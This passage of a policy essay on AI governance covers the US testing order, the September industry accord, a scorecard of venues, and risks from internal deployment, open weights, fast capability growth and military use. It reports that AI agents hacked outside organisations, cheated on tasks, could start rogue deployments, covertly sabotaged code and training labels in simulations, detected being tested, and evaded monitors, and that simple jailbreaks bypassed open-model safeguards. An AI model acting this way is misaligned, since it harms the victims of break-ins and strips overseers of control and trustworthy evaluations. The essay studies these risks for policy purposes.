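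The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mission had been to advance the science of AI safety. The new mission, as quoted by the German Marshall Fund, was to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent agency now fills in.

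The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some related work still appears through partners. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The international network, made up of nine countries and the EU, has also dropped "safety" from its name. The United States stayed in, which it might not have done under the old name. China is not a member. Members have no duty to act on one another's test results.

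### The American testing order

In June 2026, President Trump added another route for testing by signing an executive order on frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies write classified tests of hacking ability, and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before selected partners get the model. Taking part is voluntary.

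The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation's article, Mingyan Liu objects that outsiders cannot catch a mistake and that there are no published criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. Secrecy is defensible for the test questions, which could help an attacker, but much less defensible for the criteria that decide which companies get early access. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

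### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, Trump signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points. The companies will adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended. They will give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. An independent outside auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will review the auditor's reports.

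Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake".

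In early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls, but there is no date for finishing an audit. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee.

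Oddly, the auditors will start a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards and picks its own auditor, so clean reports from different companies will not be comparable. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors at least work from the same published text for every client.

The accord could have some legal consequences, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned could face a lawsuit or a case from the Federal Trade Commission. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. It is also unclear whether the administration would want to act against the companies that signed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee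 aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

Self-policing sometimes works. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised cybersecurity concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company did not act on them. The best reason to take the audits seriously is that an outside auditor with full access might have found those emails earlier.

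### Every venue on the five tests

The marks below are judgements about frontier safety commitments as they stood in early December 2026. A 2 means the venue passes the test, a 1 means it partly passes, and a 0 means it fails. A question mark means it is too early to say, and a dash means there is nothing to rate yet.

| Venue | Binds | Precise | Checked | Costly to break | Lasts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
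| EU-US council | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Officials agreed on definitions, then ministers stopped meeting |
| US-China incident channel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | Neither government has defined an incident |
| APEC statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Voluntary, with nothing on testing models |
| AI clauses in trade agreements | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | A treaty duty, but only to try |
| WTO notification rules | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Governments must announce certain rules but need not make any |
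| ISO/IEC standards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Auditors check a company's processes, not its models |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Large fines, but developers choose their own risk limits |
| Mutual recognition | – | – | – | – | – | No agreement covers frontier models |
| Export controls | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Exact for chips; the security rule for weights never took effect |
| Pax Silica and its November accord | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | Working groups, with no security standard yet |
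| Import bans on uncertified countries | – | – | – | – | – | Only a proposal |
| Summit declarations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The meetings continue but their subject changes |
| Seoul company commitments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Researchers can check publication; nobody can punish |
| White House accord | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | Dated steps, with auditors whom the companies choose |
| AI safety institutes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Skilled testers whom developers can refuse |

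Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because a zero on one test can matter more than the other scores, and a different judge might change many of the scores of one. The zeros for cost are harder to dispute, because none of those arrangements includes a penalty.

Only the WTO's notification rules, the ISO/IEC standards and the EU's AI Act have no zeros in their rows. The WTO's rules contain no safety commitment. The ISO/IEC standards cover how a company is run, so a developer can follow them and still sell a dangerous model. The AI Act is the only venue in the table where a developer owes specific safety duties, an authority can check compliance, and a breach could cost the developer a lot of money.

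The EU AI Act shows that market access can support safety duties, but it is much weaker evidence that trade councils or trade agreements could create them. Its penalty is exclusion from a large market, which is what supporters of trade venues have in mind. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to build a single market, so in a sense it comes from a very successful trade arrangement. But a parliament and 27 governments wrote the duties into law without negotiating them with the countries where most frontier developers are based, and the frontier rules don't yet use a harmonised standard.

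The institutes and the export controls have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses. Institute staff know how to look for dangerous abilities but depend on developers' goodwill. Export officials can shut a model down overnight, as they did with Anthropic's in June, but they did not publish any test that the model had failed.

### When one venue used another's work

The clearest success began at the Seoul summit, where companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, which a few had already written. The EU's Code of Practice then asked signatories for a framework, and California made one compulsory for large developers. According to the German Marshall Fund, the California law also requires them to follow what they publish and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. California's took effect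 about 20 months after the Seoul summit, less time than ISO and IEC usually take to produce a standard.

The law's weakness came from Seoul too. Companies still write their own thresholds, so the law requires them to keep their promises but doesn't ensure that those promises are good. The fine is also small for companies of this size.

Institutes can also supply trade officials with evidence. CAISI, which assesses frontier models, is in the same department as BIS, the export control agency. Together they provide what the table suggests is missing, which is testers to supply evidence and a licensing agency to impose penalties. This arrangement did not work well in the Anthropic case because outsiders had no published threshold to compare with the testers' findings.

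Trade talks could in turn give US testers access to their Chinese counterparts. Bessent expects the US-China dialogue to compare testing methods, and CAISI's staff cannot reach Chinese evaluators through the international network. If Treasury negotiators brought the two groups together, they would do something no safety venue has managed since Bletchley.

### Safety work inside a trade ministry

The American institute has been part of the Commerce Department since its founding, so its record is some evidence of whether safety work suffers there. Its mission shifted towards innovation, it largely stopped publishing reports, and its budget stayed small. Its 2025 tests of DeepSeek also had a commercial side, since they compared Chinese models with American ones and produced results useful to American companies. The findings could still be correct, and other governments could repeat the tests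 on the public weights.

However, the institute was in the same department under Biden, when it published its tests and led the international network. The change came with a new administration. In March 2025 the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, in line with White House policy. The British institute also lost "safety" from its name, although it sits in a science ministry. The choice of ministry probably matters less than what the government of the day wants.

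CAISSI's place in a department that can switch models off affects what developers are willing to reveal. A developer that shows CAISSI a dangerous ability is giving that department evidence, which could make companies more careful or make them show less. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating investigation from enforcement. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes what it finds, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, which is the FAA's job. Airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from the investigators, and the public can see whether the regulator acted on their findings.

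The administration is instead bringing CAISI closer to the White House. It planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Others at the centre have to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money.

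Liu's proposal is closer to the aviation model. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's classified tests. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would use some of the government's time with each model, which is at most 30 days.

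## Dangers these venues do not reach

The rules made in trade and standards venues apply when somebody sells, exports or certifies something, but much of the danger from frontier AI arises at other times. A developer can use a dangerous model for months without selling it, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. Standards committees take years to write a standard, have no reliable test for some of the worst risks, and have little influence over armed forces. Summits and safety institutes share several of these limits.

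### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their strongest models before customers do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of mid-July, including the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A laboratory's own agents can work on its code and help train its next model, which a customer's agents cannot do. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to result from customers' use of its models than from its own.

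One such harm is a rogue deployment, in which agents keep themselves running without the company's permission. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not robust ones. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misbehaviour and found cheating in 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks.

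Sabotage would be harder to notice. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw frontier agents covertly change code and mislabel transcripts to influence what happened later. If agents mislabeled real safety data, a developer could unknowingly train its next model on false labels. The simulations don't show how often such sabotage would happen in ordinary work.

Internal use also speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible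 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Few laws cover AI models that developers use only internally. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Using a model to write much of a commercial product's code might count as essential, but no court has ruled on this. The Act's research exemption could also protect a developer.

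California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, goes further. It requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. But the companies write the summaries, and the public can't request them under the state's records law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Congress could also override the state, and Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that would pre-empt significant parts of state law.

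Trade rules could cover what happens inside a company if governments wrote them differently. Medicines regulators already inspect foreign factories and turn away drugs from those that fail. A country could likewise admit AI services only from developers that let inspectors see how they use unreleased models. A developer would have to open its laboratory or lose those customers. The obstacle is political, since Washington would probably not accept foreign inspectors inside American laboratories. Washington has applied a trade rule inside a developer, with a June export order that covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but that order applied to people based on their nationality and set no requirements for the model.

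Outside evaluators are the best existing check. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic can still protect its secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

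Summits and institutes do little better at covering models used only inside a company. The Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" a model that is too dangerous covers internal use, but each company decides what is too dangerous. The American testing order applies shortly before a model goes to outside partners, so it does not cover a model that never leaves the company.

### Published weights

On 3 December 2026 the best model with published weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared scores on a common scale and found the date when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gaps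 could be longer.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it in October 2026 using GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The British institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for an earlier Zhipu model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

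These gaps limit what any control on closed models can achieve. On 12 June the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which matches Fable 5's score on Raschka's scale. The matching score doesn't prove that Ergo is as good at hacking, but the release shows how quickly general capability becomes available to everyone. The usual WTO waiting periods for a new rule add up to about eight months, so unless the government used the urgent procedure, open models would probably reach the capability that worried it before its rule took effect.

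Safeguards offer little protection once an open model is released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the British institute also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack.

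A government therefore has to act before publication. The EU has the legal power to do so, because releasing a model for free counts as placing it on the market, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. Fining a developer that has no business in Europe would be much harder.

Hardware offers another, weaker means of control. At one byte each, Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 1.1 terabytes, which nearly fills the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Few people own such a server, so cloud companies could check who rents one and for what. A determined criminal could get around such checks by using stolen credentials or a careless provider, or by compressing the model to fit on fewer chips.

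Open models also have real benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. It also reports that the US government considered banning open weights and decided against it. Even a few months' delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing software. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Uren (2026) reads a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities out of malicious hands. If that reading is right, governments would do best to use the delay for patching.

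Institutes can at least test published weights, but they cannot withdraw a model either. The summits' record is worse. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a safety framework by November 2025, and it later released GLM-5.3.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held through a three-year standards project, the length would double ten times, and models in late 2029 would complete tasks that take a person about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 working years.

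| Instrument | Time taken | Growth in task length, if the trend held |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Same day | None |
| British institute's tests of Zhipu's June model | About a month | 1.2-fold |
| White House accord, from signing to first deadline | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| WTO comment and waiting periods | 8 months | 5-fold |
| Seoul promise to California law | 20 months | 47-fold |
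| Typical ISO/IEC project | 36 months | 1,000-fold |
| EN 18286, from request to citation | 41 months | 2,700-fold |

The thousandfold figure is fragile because small errors in the doubling time compound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but even a 10 per cent change would put three-year growth between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. The task lengths could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, roughly the pace before 2024, three-year growth would be only 35-fold.

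The trend also comes mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on right and wrong answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models are improving at this work too, but more slowly than the headline trend suggests, and a model that succeeds half the time is not ready to work alone.

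The estimate could also be too low, since METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. A pass mark set today would probably be out of date even after 35-fold growth.

Standards bodies can work faster than their usual three years. ISO publishes workshop agreements, which interested parties write outside the committees, and specifications that need only a committee's vote. A committee could also standardise the slow-changing parts, such as how to run a test and what records to keep, and leave the thresholds to a regulator that can revise them every few months. The letter to Anthropic was the fastest instrument in the table, but it came without a published test. The British institute took about a month and published its methods and results. Summits are too infrequent to help much, since the next one, in June 2027, comes 16 months after the last.

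### A test that works

A standard for frontier AI needs a test that can fail a dangerous model, and evaluators do not yet have one for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

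Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing. The finding is worrying because limited ability protects only temporarily, and evaluators are already losing the means to measure it. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

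A model's record in public use provides some reassurance, but inspectors deciding whether to admit a new model would not have one, and neither would anyone assessing a model that stays inside the company. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It also worried that the model had detected it was being tested.

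The best reply is that a standard can require precautions without proof of good behaviour. Anthropic's report describes sealed test environments, reviews of code changes and monitoring of its internal agents, all of which an auditor can inspect. In METR's early-2026 study, monitors caught more than 80 per cent of attempts in artificial scenarios. If a monitor missed one attempt in five at random, three attempts in a row would go undetected less than 1 per cent of the time. But a capable agent that found a blind spot could use it every time. The summer's break-ins also began in environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

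Institutes face the same scientific problem, but they can replace a failed test within weeks, whereas a committee would have to reopen a published standard.

### Military and intelligence use

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers does not cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and WTO members may restrict trade in arms and military supplies on security grounds. Even the 2023 proposal to certify countries left out military AI. Export controls cover military users, but only foreign ones, so they do not restrict the exporting country's own army.

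These exemptions leave serious dangers uncovered. An army could give an AI agent control of weapons before anyone understood how it behaved under attack, and an intelligence agency could deploy a model on foreign networks and lose control of it. Secrecy makes both dangers harder to detect. Under the American testing order, the National Security Agency decides which commercial models are dangerously good at hacking, and it also hacks foreign networks itself.

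Civilian rules still have some effect, because armed forces buy models from the same companies as everyone else. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A safeguard that a developer builds for its commercial model may carry over to the military version, and the AI Act still covers a general-purpose model that is also on sale to the public. But a military customer can ask for the safeguards to be removed, and if one supplier refuses, a government can usually find another. Amodei lists Anthropic's clash with the department among the safety decisions that cost the company money, according to Mowshowitz's account of the exchange with Calvin.

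Armed forces also have their own rules. A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons. The directive is more specific than anything a trade body has written on the subject, but the department can rewrite it and outsiders can't check compliance.

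Summits have at least addressed military AI. About 60 countries endorsed principles for it at a separate summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not, and the principles are not binding. Safety institutes mostly test commercial models, and a government that wanted them to test its weapons would be unlikely to publish the results. Direct talks between rivals have got further. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed human control of nuclear weapons decisions, though neither government has offered a way to verify this control.
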